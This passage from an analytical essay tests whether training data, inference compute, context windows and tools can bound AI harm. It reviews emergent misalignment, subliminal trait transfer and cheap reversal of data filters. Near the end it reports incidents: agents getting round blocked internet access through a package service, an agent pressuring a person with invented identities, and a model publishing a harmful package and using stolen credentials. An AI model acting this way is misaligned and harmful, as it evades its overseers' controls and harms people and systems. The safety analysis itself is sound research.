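O'Brien and colleagues then supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and put these to filtered and unfiltered models with and without the abstracts. Both did well when given the abstracts. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read about biology and answer questions on it. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, and it stopped models from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who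 both retrained the model and supplied the text.

Filters can also miss unwanted text. Rathi and Radford recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents. A few of those documents quoted a French phrase. A filter that can only keep or remove whole documents must either leave such passages in or discard a lot of harmless text with them.

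### Facts that no document states

Even a perfect filter removes only direct statements of a fact, so indirect evidence for it may remain. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could work out a fact from such evidence. They gave five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo, made-up names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on about 5,000 examples per city. Each example gave the distance or direction between a renamed city and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away.

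One distance places the disguised city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second distance leaves two possible points, and a third determines which is correct, so no single example identifies the city. After the training, the researchers asked the model what City 50337 was, with no examples in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. It named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to answer questions about local food, giving the right dish a probability of 57 percent when the alternatives were dishes from neighboring countries.

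In another task, the models were trained only on the results of individual coin flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could tell which coin a model had been trained on from the probabilities it gave for each bias in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

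Treutlein and colleagues were cautious about these results. The models did poorly at identifying a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions. The training sets also contained little besides the relevant evidence, whereas real pretraining data would scatter it among millions of other documents. In 2024 the researchers thought that existing models were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. That judgment is dated, since it concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 already outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

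Later work found related abilities. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained on examples of choosing the risky option described themselves as risk-takers when asked, although no example contained such a description. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained on data that agreed with some sources and contradicted others, then absorbed more from the reliable sources than from the unreliable ones. A censor reading one document at a time would find nothing to remove in any of these cases. A table of distances, for example, is harmless, and the city can be identified only by combining the distances.

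### Narrow training with broad effects

Training data can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the data never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes recommended violence or expressed a wish to take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on flawed code presented as teaching material. The change therefore depended on the apparent purpose of the code as well as on its flaws.

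The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues found 20 percent of answers misaligned on eight questions selected for interesting behavior, but only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 code examples each. Only two showed it in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. One, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote "end the friendship," and after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun.

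Developers can often prevent this. In five of the seven runs that produced the effect, stopping the training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice about ordinary subjects such as car maintenance can also cause broad misbehavior, and that 200 harmless examples suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. Both remedies are barriers, because they depend on somebody testing for the right behavior at the right time.

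Nobody can yet read a dataset and work out which behaviors it will change, or by how much, so it is hard to choose what to test for. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior sometimes showed very different kinds. Domingues and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects, and that other teams have produced the effect with data as harmless as aesthetic preferences.

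### Traits passed on through numbers

A careful reader could have noticed the flaws in the insecure code, but Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which a reader would see nothing unusual. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists and ask for its favorite animal. The student may answer "cat" far more often than before. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Cloud and colleagues also showed misaligned behavior spreading from teacher to student.

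The trait can survive many rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers started with teachers that mentioned owls in every answer about animals, then trained each new student on numbers from the one before. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first students and 21.1 percent in the tenth generation. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so the trait might fade more in a typical chain. When they removed the standard instructions at the start of each conversation, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait.

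The effect usually requires the student to start from the same original model as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network, whose particular parameters turn a bias toward cats into a slight shift in the numbers it produces. Only a student with the same starting parameters can turn the shift back into the bias. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. They consider the effect too fragile to pass traits on dependably. However, Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so the explanation may not cover those results.

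Researchers also disagree about where the signal is. Cloud and colleagues reported that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number with an independent random draw, keeping only how often the teacher had begun its answers with each number, and still found between 40 and 92 percent of the effect in small models with 160 million parameters.

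This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the numbers contain information about the teacher. An inspector can check every line of such a dataset and still miss some of its effects on a model trained on it.

### No maximum effect per document

A worst-case bound based on training data would require a limit on how much one document can add to a model's abilities. That limit is easy to state for a program that only stores and retrieves documents, because it can supply only what they contain. But developers train models to handle cases that the training data did not include. Whenever a model succeeds on such a case, the data have had an effect beyond their contents, and no known law limits how large that effect can be.

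The effect of a document also depends on things outside it. GPT-4 learned more than GPT-3.5 from the same distances. The same insecure code changed the behavior of two very large models in every run but did not change most of the smaller ones. An upper limit on the harm per document would have to hold for every model and training method, including future ones, and for every combination with other documents.

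In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes to predict protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses. They then tested how well each model could rank the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained with viral proteins and by 0.071 for models trained without them, about 36 percent as much (uncertainty range 13 to 60 percent). Multiplying the number of viral proteins in the filtered data, which was zero, by any conversion factor would have predicted no ability. Similar proteins from other organisms remained in the data and may account for some of the improvement, but a developer who had counted only viral proteins would have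 missed them.

A safety ceiling requires a maximum for a model's ability on unfamiliar tasks, but the standard guarantees in learning theory set a minimum for its ability on familiar ones. A typical guarantee puts an upper limit on the model's error on new cases, provided that those cases come from the same source as the training data.

The argument from generalization doesn't prove that no maximum exists. Somebody may yet find a maximum for a restricted kind of model or task, as the bank's code shows for a restricted kind of fact. Generalization also fails often. GPT-3.5 named the wrong city, or none, in 44 percent of its answers. But those failures are observations about particular models, and the next model may succeed.

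### What filtering is still good for

Supporters of filtering can accept all of this, because they claim only that filtering makes dangerous knowledge harder to get, not that it sets a ceiling. The evidence for that claim is good. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered by document, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model also scored near chance on questions from two medical exams.

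In both the medical and the protein experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. The filtered models also improved with size, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so the difference between them widened. This is consistent with larger models being better at filling gaps in their data. The difference is useful to a developer deciding whether to filter, but a ceiling has to be based on what the filtered model can do, which kept increasing with size.

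Filtering protects much less once an attacker has the model's parameters and the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest protein model with 12 to 20 hours of computation on one H100 chip, for less than $80. They estimate that reversing the filter from *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain than the computation. The biology documents and test questions they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and material that is actually dangerous may be harder to assemble.

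O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies. Other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that attackers could manipulate more easily. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes training a model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a known set of parameters, which the developer then deletes. The developer can keep the complete version for trusted users. The paper predicts that this method will share filtering's weakness when someone puts the missing information in the prompt.

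A filter therefore belongs with the barriers in the last step of the calculation. It can justify a lower estimate of the probability that a user gets dangerous help, but not leaving that help out of the worst case.

### Training data and the five tests

The table compares the general use of filtered data with the special case that the data processing inequality does cover, a randomly chosen secret.

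| Test | Filtered data as a limit on capability | Training data as a limit on knowledge of a random secret |
|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | Pass. The developer can fix the dataset before training. | Pass, for the same reason. |
| Completely counted | Fail. Reading the documents doesn't reveal everything they imply together, or a trait hidden in lists of numbers. | Pass only if the data include no copy of the secret and nothing derived from it. |
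| Unable to grow unseen | Fail, unless the developer controls all later training and everything that enters the prompt. | Pass only if the model can neither look the secret up nor test its guesses. |
| Known conversion factor | Fail. Generalization leaves no known maximum effect per document. | Pass. With *n* equally likely values, a single guess has at most one chance in *n*. |
| Low enough to be useful | Neither pass nor fail, since there is no ceiling to judge. | Pass, if the secret is long. A random 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. |

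A developer who wants to keep a model out of a computer system can therefore rely much more on a random key than on the model's ignorance of how the system works, but must still check what else is public. Many encryption systems use a pair of keys, one secret and one published, and the published key determines the secret one, just as 8,633 determines its factors, 89 and 97. If the published key is in the training data, the inequality no longer protects the secret key, and the only protection left is the amount of computation needed to work it out.

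## Testing inference compute and context length

If a secret is protected only by the work needed to find it, an operator can still limit how much work a model does. Inference compute measures that work. A model uses inference compute, but not training compute, each time it acts, so a thousand copies need a thousand times as much inference compute as one. Providers already meter it for billing, and an operator can cut it off.

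Operators usually set the budget in tokens. At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and a model that uses ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much computation. A token budget therefore limits computation only if the model is specified.

### Long runs and repeated attempts

An operator can use a large token budget for one long run, in which the model reasons, tries something, looks at the result and corrects its mistakes. The operator can also divide the same tokens among many short attempts, or among several agents that work on different parts of a job at the same time.

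Repeated attempts are the easiest to analyze. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and somebody can tell when one has succeeded, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is 9.6 percent in ten attempts, 63 percent in 100, and 95 percent in 300. The extra attempts help only if someone can check the results. An attacker guessing passwords can see which one opens the account and discard the rest. Someone who asks for 300 bridge designs and can't tell a good one from a bad one has to pick at random, so the chance of picking a good one is still 1 percent.

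Repeated attempts at a task also tend to fail for the same reasons. If a model has a 2 percent chance per attempt of solving half of the tasks and no chance of solving the rest, its average success rate is still 1 percent, but it can't solve more than half of the tasks no matter how many attempts it gets.

For a worst case, a simpler formula is safer. The chance of success in *n* attempts can't exceed *n* × *p*, whether or not the attempts are independent, as long as no attempt has a better chance than *p*. This sometimes gives a useful upper limit. Suppose a model with no tools and a budget of one million output tokens must guess a random eight-digit code. If a token can hold up to three digits, each guess takes three tokens, so the model can make at most 333,333 guesses, each with a 1 in 100 million chance. Its chance of finding the code is at most a third of 1 percent, however capable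 it is. If the operator lets it run programs, this limit no longer applies, because a few dozen tokens are enough to write a program that tries every code.

For most tasks nobody can calculate *p*, and a few attempts give a poor estimate of it. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt fails five times in a row 59 percent of the time. An evaluator who stopped after five attempts might conclude that the model can't do the task, even though an attacker with 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed.

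### What larger budgets have bought

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces the chart OpenAI used to announce o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, o1's score rose from about 20 percent to about 80 percent as inference compute increased a hundredfold. Several other models have improved by a similar amount with the same increase in compute, although some level off sooner.

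Tests of hacking skill show the same kind of curve. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in March 2026, describes tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

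AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If each 25-fold increase in tokens kept adding 25 percentage points, reaching 55 percent would take 1.25 billion tokens. At the same prices, a run of that length would cost less than $1,500, which a criminal gang could easily afford, though it is a lot for a routine test.

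In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks beyond hacking. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget that evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
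| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two largest averages are rough, because the gains differed widely between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* instead starts from one million tokens and reports a gain of about 25 percent on those two benchmarks from a tenfold increase.

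HealthBench scores barely changed with longer runs, but they rose by 14 points when McFadyen and colleagues let models give any number of answers and counted the best one. Models often followed a good answer with a worse one, so a user who couldn't recognize the best answer would have gained less.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the model's score by 25 points when the researchers told it whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. With feedback, later attempts can be more likely to succeed than the first. A *p* measured on first attempts would then be too low, and *n* × *p* would not be a ceiling.

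All ten models in the main set of hacking tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI points out that a score taken while performance is still rising is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A score that has levelled off doesn't establish an upper bound either, since different tools or another way of dividing the budget might produce larger gains, as McFadyen and colleagues warn.

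### Why a fixed budget buys more each year

Developers keep getting more out of each token, as they do out of each training operation. AISI measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. With budgets fixed at 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models' horizon on hacking tasks has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the best models a year later could complete tasks almost six times as long on the same budget.

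Raising the token budget to 50 million lengthened the best model's horizon from 2 hours to about 14. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. However, AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

The METR hypothesis about OpenAI's losses, that models differ in how much they gain from extra tokens, is also relevant here. Techkoll reports that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich described it in a note of December 5, 2026, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Capability indexes would reflect how well a model uses extra tokens because they let models vary how many they use. If the three researchers are right, a developer can change how much a model gains from extra tokens without any visible change in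 loss.

For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would take with the fewest tokens that any observed agent needed. The two rose together, which comes close to giving a conversion factor between human time and tokens. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that much of this isn't inference scaling. Larger tasks take more work for AI systems, as they do for people, and within a certain range the AI's cost stays at a constant fraction of what a person would charge. Tokens therefore look like a reasonable measure of labor. If this relationship always held, a budget of 100,000 tokens would prevent a model from doing any task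 that takes a person an hour.

AISI doesn't present the trend as a law. Tasks vary a great deal around it, human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty, and the minimum may fall as models improve. A ceiling requires the lowest possible values, and these are only the lowest anyone has observed.

Developers can also save and reuse the results of computation, unlike the energy a capacitor has discharged. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the program play much better. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. After each round of training, the network could produce in one step some of the results that had previously required a long search, and a new search could start from the improved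 network. A developer who does the same with a language model uses inference compute now to get better results from the same amount of compute later.

### What a single pass cannot do

The smallest budget an operator could allow is a single pass, in which the model reads its input and produces one token without writing out any reasoning. A theorem limits what the model can do in a single pass.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process their input in a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once. A longer input therefore adds more parallel computation, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps that each depend on the previous one.

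William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that any problem a transformer can solve in one pass is in a class called TC⁰, assuming that the number of digits in its internal arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of components that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each component checks whether enough of its inputs are on.

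Tracking the order of five cups as someone swaps pairs of them is probably outside TC⁰. If TC⁰ is as limited as most complexity theorists believe, any given transformer can't reliably give the final order in one pass once the list of swaps is long enough.

The task becomes easy if the model can write down the order after each swap. The model runs through all its layers again for each new token, and it can read what it wrote before. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P this way if the number of reasoning tokens can grow as a fixed power of the input's length. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

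The theorem about single passes is hard to turn into a limit on harm. It concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it doesn't give the input length at which a particular model will fail. TC⁰ also includes multiplication and sorting, and many dangerous answers require only recall.

Measurements give a better idea of how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some tests allowed long answers or several turns, so not all were single passes. Forbidding written reasoning also removes text that a monitor could have read.

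### What the context window limits

The context window strictly limits a model's working memory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, so a window of 200,000 tokens holds at most 3.3 million bits, about 415 kilobytes. If a model has no other storage, its behavior cannot depend on more than that amount of information about its past.

Long runs soon fill the context window, so developers often use compaction, in which software replaces the older part of the history with a summary. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the smallest window was 200,000 tokens, and the software compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000. This let runs use up to 30 million tokens.

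Some information doesn't fit in a short summary, whoever writes it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, 2026) shows that writing such a summary is equivalent to a standard problem in communication theory, in which one person sees some data and sends a single short message to another, who must answer a question about the data. Known minimum lengths for the message therefore also apply to the summary.

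For example, an agent might have opened 10,000 files from a vast collection and need to check whether it has already opened a given file. If it must recognize every file it has opened and may wrongly flag only 1 percent of the others, its record of opened files needs at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits per file. That comes to about 66,000 bits, or 4,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token summary is too short.

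The agent can get around this by saving the list to a disk and looking up names when it needs them. Search software does much the same with documents, placing only the relevant passages in the window. Agents can also hand work to each other. A thousand agents could each read a different 100,000-token report and pass back a 150-token summary. The reports come to 100 million tokens, but the summaries take up only 150,000, so one more agent can read all the summaries. The summaries may leave out details that matter only in combination, although the last agent can send the others back to look again.

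A small context window doesn't limit what a system can compute. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one symbol at a time, yet with enough tape it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Unlike Turing machines, language models make mistakes, and these accumulate. At 99.9 percent reliability per step, only 37 percent of runs get through 1,000 steps without an error. But that limit comes from the error rate, which developers can lower by having agents check their work.

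A shorter window can even make a system less safe. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines how systems drop side constraints when software shortens their history. It covers six ways of shortening, from cutting off old text to having a language model summarize it. A summary could easily omit an instruction never to touch the payroll records, because that instruction may have nothing to do with the current step. If the operator was relying on the instruction, omitting it removes a barrier.

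### Rules for inference

Legal thresholds for training compute don't limit how much computation anyone uses to run a model afterwards. Ord offers a rough formula in which multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance as much as multiplying pretraining compute by about five (10^0.7). Running a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would make it perform like one trained on about 10^26.8 FLOP, which is above the thresholds in the EU, California and New York. The formula works only while extra computation keeps helping. Ord notes that many methods level off, but that developers are quickly finding ways to go further.

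Ord sees serious problems with adding inference to the threshold. Regulators can list the models that exceed a training threshold, but an inference threshold would depend on how each customer uses a model. As a possible compromise, Ord suggests a lower training threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long inference. This would cover more of the dangerous models but still wouldn't limit anyone's use of them.

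The companies that run the computers are the obvious ones to enforce a limit on use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting inference, and finds that commercial technology for fifteen of them is already in production. One option is to make cloud providers check their customers' identities and keep records, as banks do. This is easier with a few large customers who rent chips for long training runs than with a large volume of automated requests. A user can also split a job across many accounts, and monitoring every request intrudes on privacy.

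Ansari's favorable ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and controls at cloud providers don't apply to a copy on someone's own computer. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

### Limits on scale and speed

The case for budgets is stronger for harms that require a lot of work. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. If a new ability takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can apply it to only 1 percent as many tasks at once. A thief who stole the model's parameters would still have to pay for the computation. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than human workers,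 which would give researchers time to study the systems before they spread.

Some harms require tokens for each victim. If defrauding one person takes a 5,000-token conversation, a budget of one million tokens a day allows at most 200 such conversations a day, provided the model can't pass the work to another system or send everyone the same message.

A budget protects less well against harms that need only one success. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the hacking tests, proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 1 percent succeed, the cost per success is $1,000. That would deter a thief who expects to take $50 from each victim, but not one who expects to take a million dollars from a single bank. Because the measure is an average, an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt would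 pay only $10.

An hourly limit works like a limit on the power a machine draws. The total can still grow indefinitely, but people have time to notice a problem and cut off the supply. The limit has to cover all of a system's agents together, since 100 agents with separate limits can do 100 times as much in an hour as one agent.

### How both quantities score

| Test | Inference compute | Context length |
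|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | Pass. The operator can set a maximum before the run. | Pass. The operator knows the size of the window. |
| Completely counted | Pass only if the count includes every agent, every retry, and any other model or program that the system starts. | Fail, unless the system has no files, no search and no other agents. |
| Unable to grow unseen | Pass only if nobody can run the model, or another one for it, on computers outside the budget. | Fail if the system can save notes or start more agents. |
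| Known conversion factor | Fail in general, because new models do more with each token. Pass for guesses at a random secret by a model without tools. | Fail. A dangerous request can be a few words long. |
| Low enough to be useful | Pass for the random secret, and for harms that use a known minimum of tokens per victim. Otherwise there is no ceiling to judge. | Neither pass nor fail, since there is no ceiling on harm to judge. |

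Counting every token is difficult even in careful research. McFadyen and colleagues' budgets covered the tested model's input, output and reasoning, but not the tokens used by a second model that stopped runs when the answers became repetitive. The omission made no difference to safety in their experiment, but an operator who left out a helper model in the same way would measure only part of the system's computation.

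A small inference budget doesn't guarantee small harm. A model may need only one token to approve a payment, whether the payment is for ten dollars or ten million. The amount depends on what the surrounding software will carry out, which a token count doesn't measure.

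## Testing tool access

A system's tools determine what it can reach, and an operator can list them in advance. This makes tool access the closest match so far to drawing a boundary, the first step of the energy calculation.

A ceiling on a system's hazard has to come from what each tool can release, such as joules, dollars or customer records. The number of tools is not a useful measure, because a system with one tool that can move any amount of money is more dangerous than a system with fifty tools that look up train times.

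### A robot arm next to a person

Suppose the tool is a robot arm in a factory. An arm of mass *m* moving at speed *v* carries ½*mv*² of kinetic energy, whatever software chooses its movements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses this energy to limit injuries from contact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the calculation step by step.

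The limits are based on the force at which pain begins, which researchers at the University of Mainz measured by pressing slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. ISO's limits for slow contact include 65 newtons on the face, 140 on the chest and 160 on the forearm. For most parts of the body, ISO allows twice as much force in an impact shorter than half a second. ISO published the method in 2016 and carried it over unchanged into its 2025 standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), limiting power and force is now part of the standard's binding requirements, though the figures for each body region are in an advisory annex.

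To convert a force into a speed, the method treats the arm and the body part as two masses, *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ, with a spring of stiffness *k* between them to represent the flesh. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed

½ × *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ) × *v*²

A spring that pushes back with force *F* holds *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two amounts equal gives the highest permitted speed:

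*v* = *F* × √[(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ) / (*k* × *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ)]

For the forearm, ISO uses a mass of 2 kilograms and a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre. For a robot with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load, ISO's rule of thumb counts half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, or 12 kilograms. At the brief-impact limit of 320 newtons, the flesh can absorb 1.28 joules, and the robot can move at 1.2 metres a second. The robot then carries about 9 joules, but most of that never enters the flesh because the forearm moves away.

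A forearm trapped against a table can't move away, so the flesh has to absorb all the energy. Zanella and colleagues recommend the slow-contact limit for this case, at which the flesh can absorb only 0.32 joules and the robot's permitted speed falls to 0.23 metres a second. They consider it needlessly cautious to assume a trapped limb everywhere, since this makes robots slow. But a worst-case bound has to assume one wherever a limb could get trapped.

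Only part of this result holds regardless of the software. If the motors can drive the arm at 2 metres a second, the strict ceiling on the impact energy is 24 joules, or 75 times what the trapped forearm can take without pain. The lower figure holds only if something limits the speed. Weak motors do this reliably, and a separate safety circuit can too, but a speed limit in a program that the model can edit is no more reliable than the software checks on the Therac-25. ISO's rule of thumb can also underestimate the mass in some arm positions, which makes the permitted speed too high.

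Some designers limit the energy itself by placing a counter, called a virtual energy tank, between the controlling program and the motors. Each push lowers the count, and when it reaches zero the program can't add more energy. Zanella and colleagues report that this also works for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, both during and after training. A tank that starts too full provides no useful limit. Designers also limit power, because even a small amount of energy can be dangerous if the motors deliver it all at once.

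The calculation also assumes a fairly blunt surface. A needle can cause sharp pain at an energy that would be harmless from a foam ball, and anyone can attach a sharp tool to a robot. Under the 2025 standard, engineers can validate only a particular application as safe for working alongside people, not the robot on its own.

### A refund agent with a daily cap

A spending cap limits money in the same way that the energy tank limits energy. For example, a shop might have an AI agent answer customers and pay refunds, with payment software that rejects any refund that would take the day's total above $5,000. The agent can't pay out more than that in a day, even if the model makes a mistake, a customer tricks it or a thief takes control of it.

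This ceiling is as firm as one based on energy, but it needs the same care in counting:

- If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can pay $5,000 just before and $5,000 just after, so the most it can pay in one hour is $10,000.
- If nobody checks the account for seven full days, those days can overlap eight calendar days, and the ceiling is $40,000.
- If the shop runs several agents, they must share one total.
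- If two $3,000 refunds arrive at the same moment, the software must finish the first before it checks the second. Otherwise both can pass.
- If the agent can also issue vouchers or send replacement goods, their value has to count toward the cap.

The conversion factor is simple, because each dollar of refunds costs the shop one dollar, plus any fees. The shop can also choose how low to set the cap. A low cap will sometimes delay legitimate refunds until a person approves them, but the shop can estimate how often this will happen from its past sales.

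### What the cap leaves open

The agent has to look up orders to decide on refunds, so it can read names, addresses and lists of purchases. Without refunding any money, it could give a customer's address to a violent former partner or tell someone with a nut allergy that a cake contains no nuts. It could also keep the total paid out at zero by refusing every refund, including the ones the shop owes. Like Haddon's second kind of injury, this harm comes from a lack, in this case of money the customers are owed.

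The shop can limit some of these harms by applying *least privilege*, the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires. The lookup tool could return one order at a time, only for the signed-in customer, and omit the address. If it returns at most 300 orders a day, the agent can leak at most 300 new orders a day. This cap limits the size of a leak but not its consequences, because the harm from one leaked record depends on who gets it.

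False statements are harder to limit. The shop could restrict the agent to 40 replies that a person has checked beforehand. But customers ask questions that no list covers, and answering those is usually the reason for using a language model.

### Tools with no fixed list of effects

The refund tool accepts an order number and an amount, so its owner can list everything it does. A browser can do whatever any website lets a visitor do, and people add and change websites every day. A code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, can do anything its computer and network connections allow, including creating new tools.

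Even a simple tool can have effects that a list of tools would miss. In some tests, OpenAI blocked internet access but let models install software packages through an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately used this service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

Tools can also do more together than separately. An agent that can both read private files and send email can leak the files, which it couldn't do with either tool alone. A reviewer who approves twenty tools one at a time examines none of the 190 pairs or 1,140 groups of three they can form. Agents can also do more together. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and divided up the work through their messages, so each one could benefit from access that another had gained.

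A model with no tools can still affect the world through people who read its text. A programmer who copies a model's code into a product is doing what a tool would have done. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) describes a test by AISI in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving harmful code. The agent needed tools to contact that person, but a list of those tools would not have included the person's power to approve the code.

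The greatest harm may come from resources that the operator doesn't own, much as a spark can set off a depot full of petrol. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library. In the hour or so that the package was online, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for harmful code. Although the model had no prior information about the company, it used login details from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

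### Present and reachable capabilities

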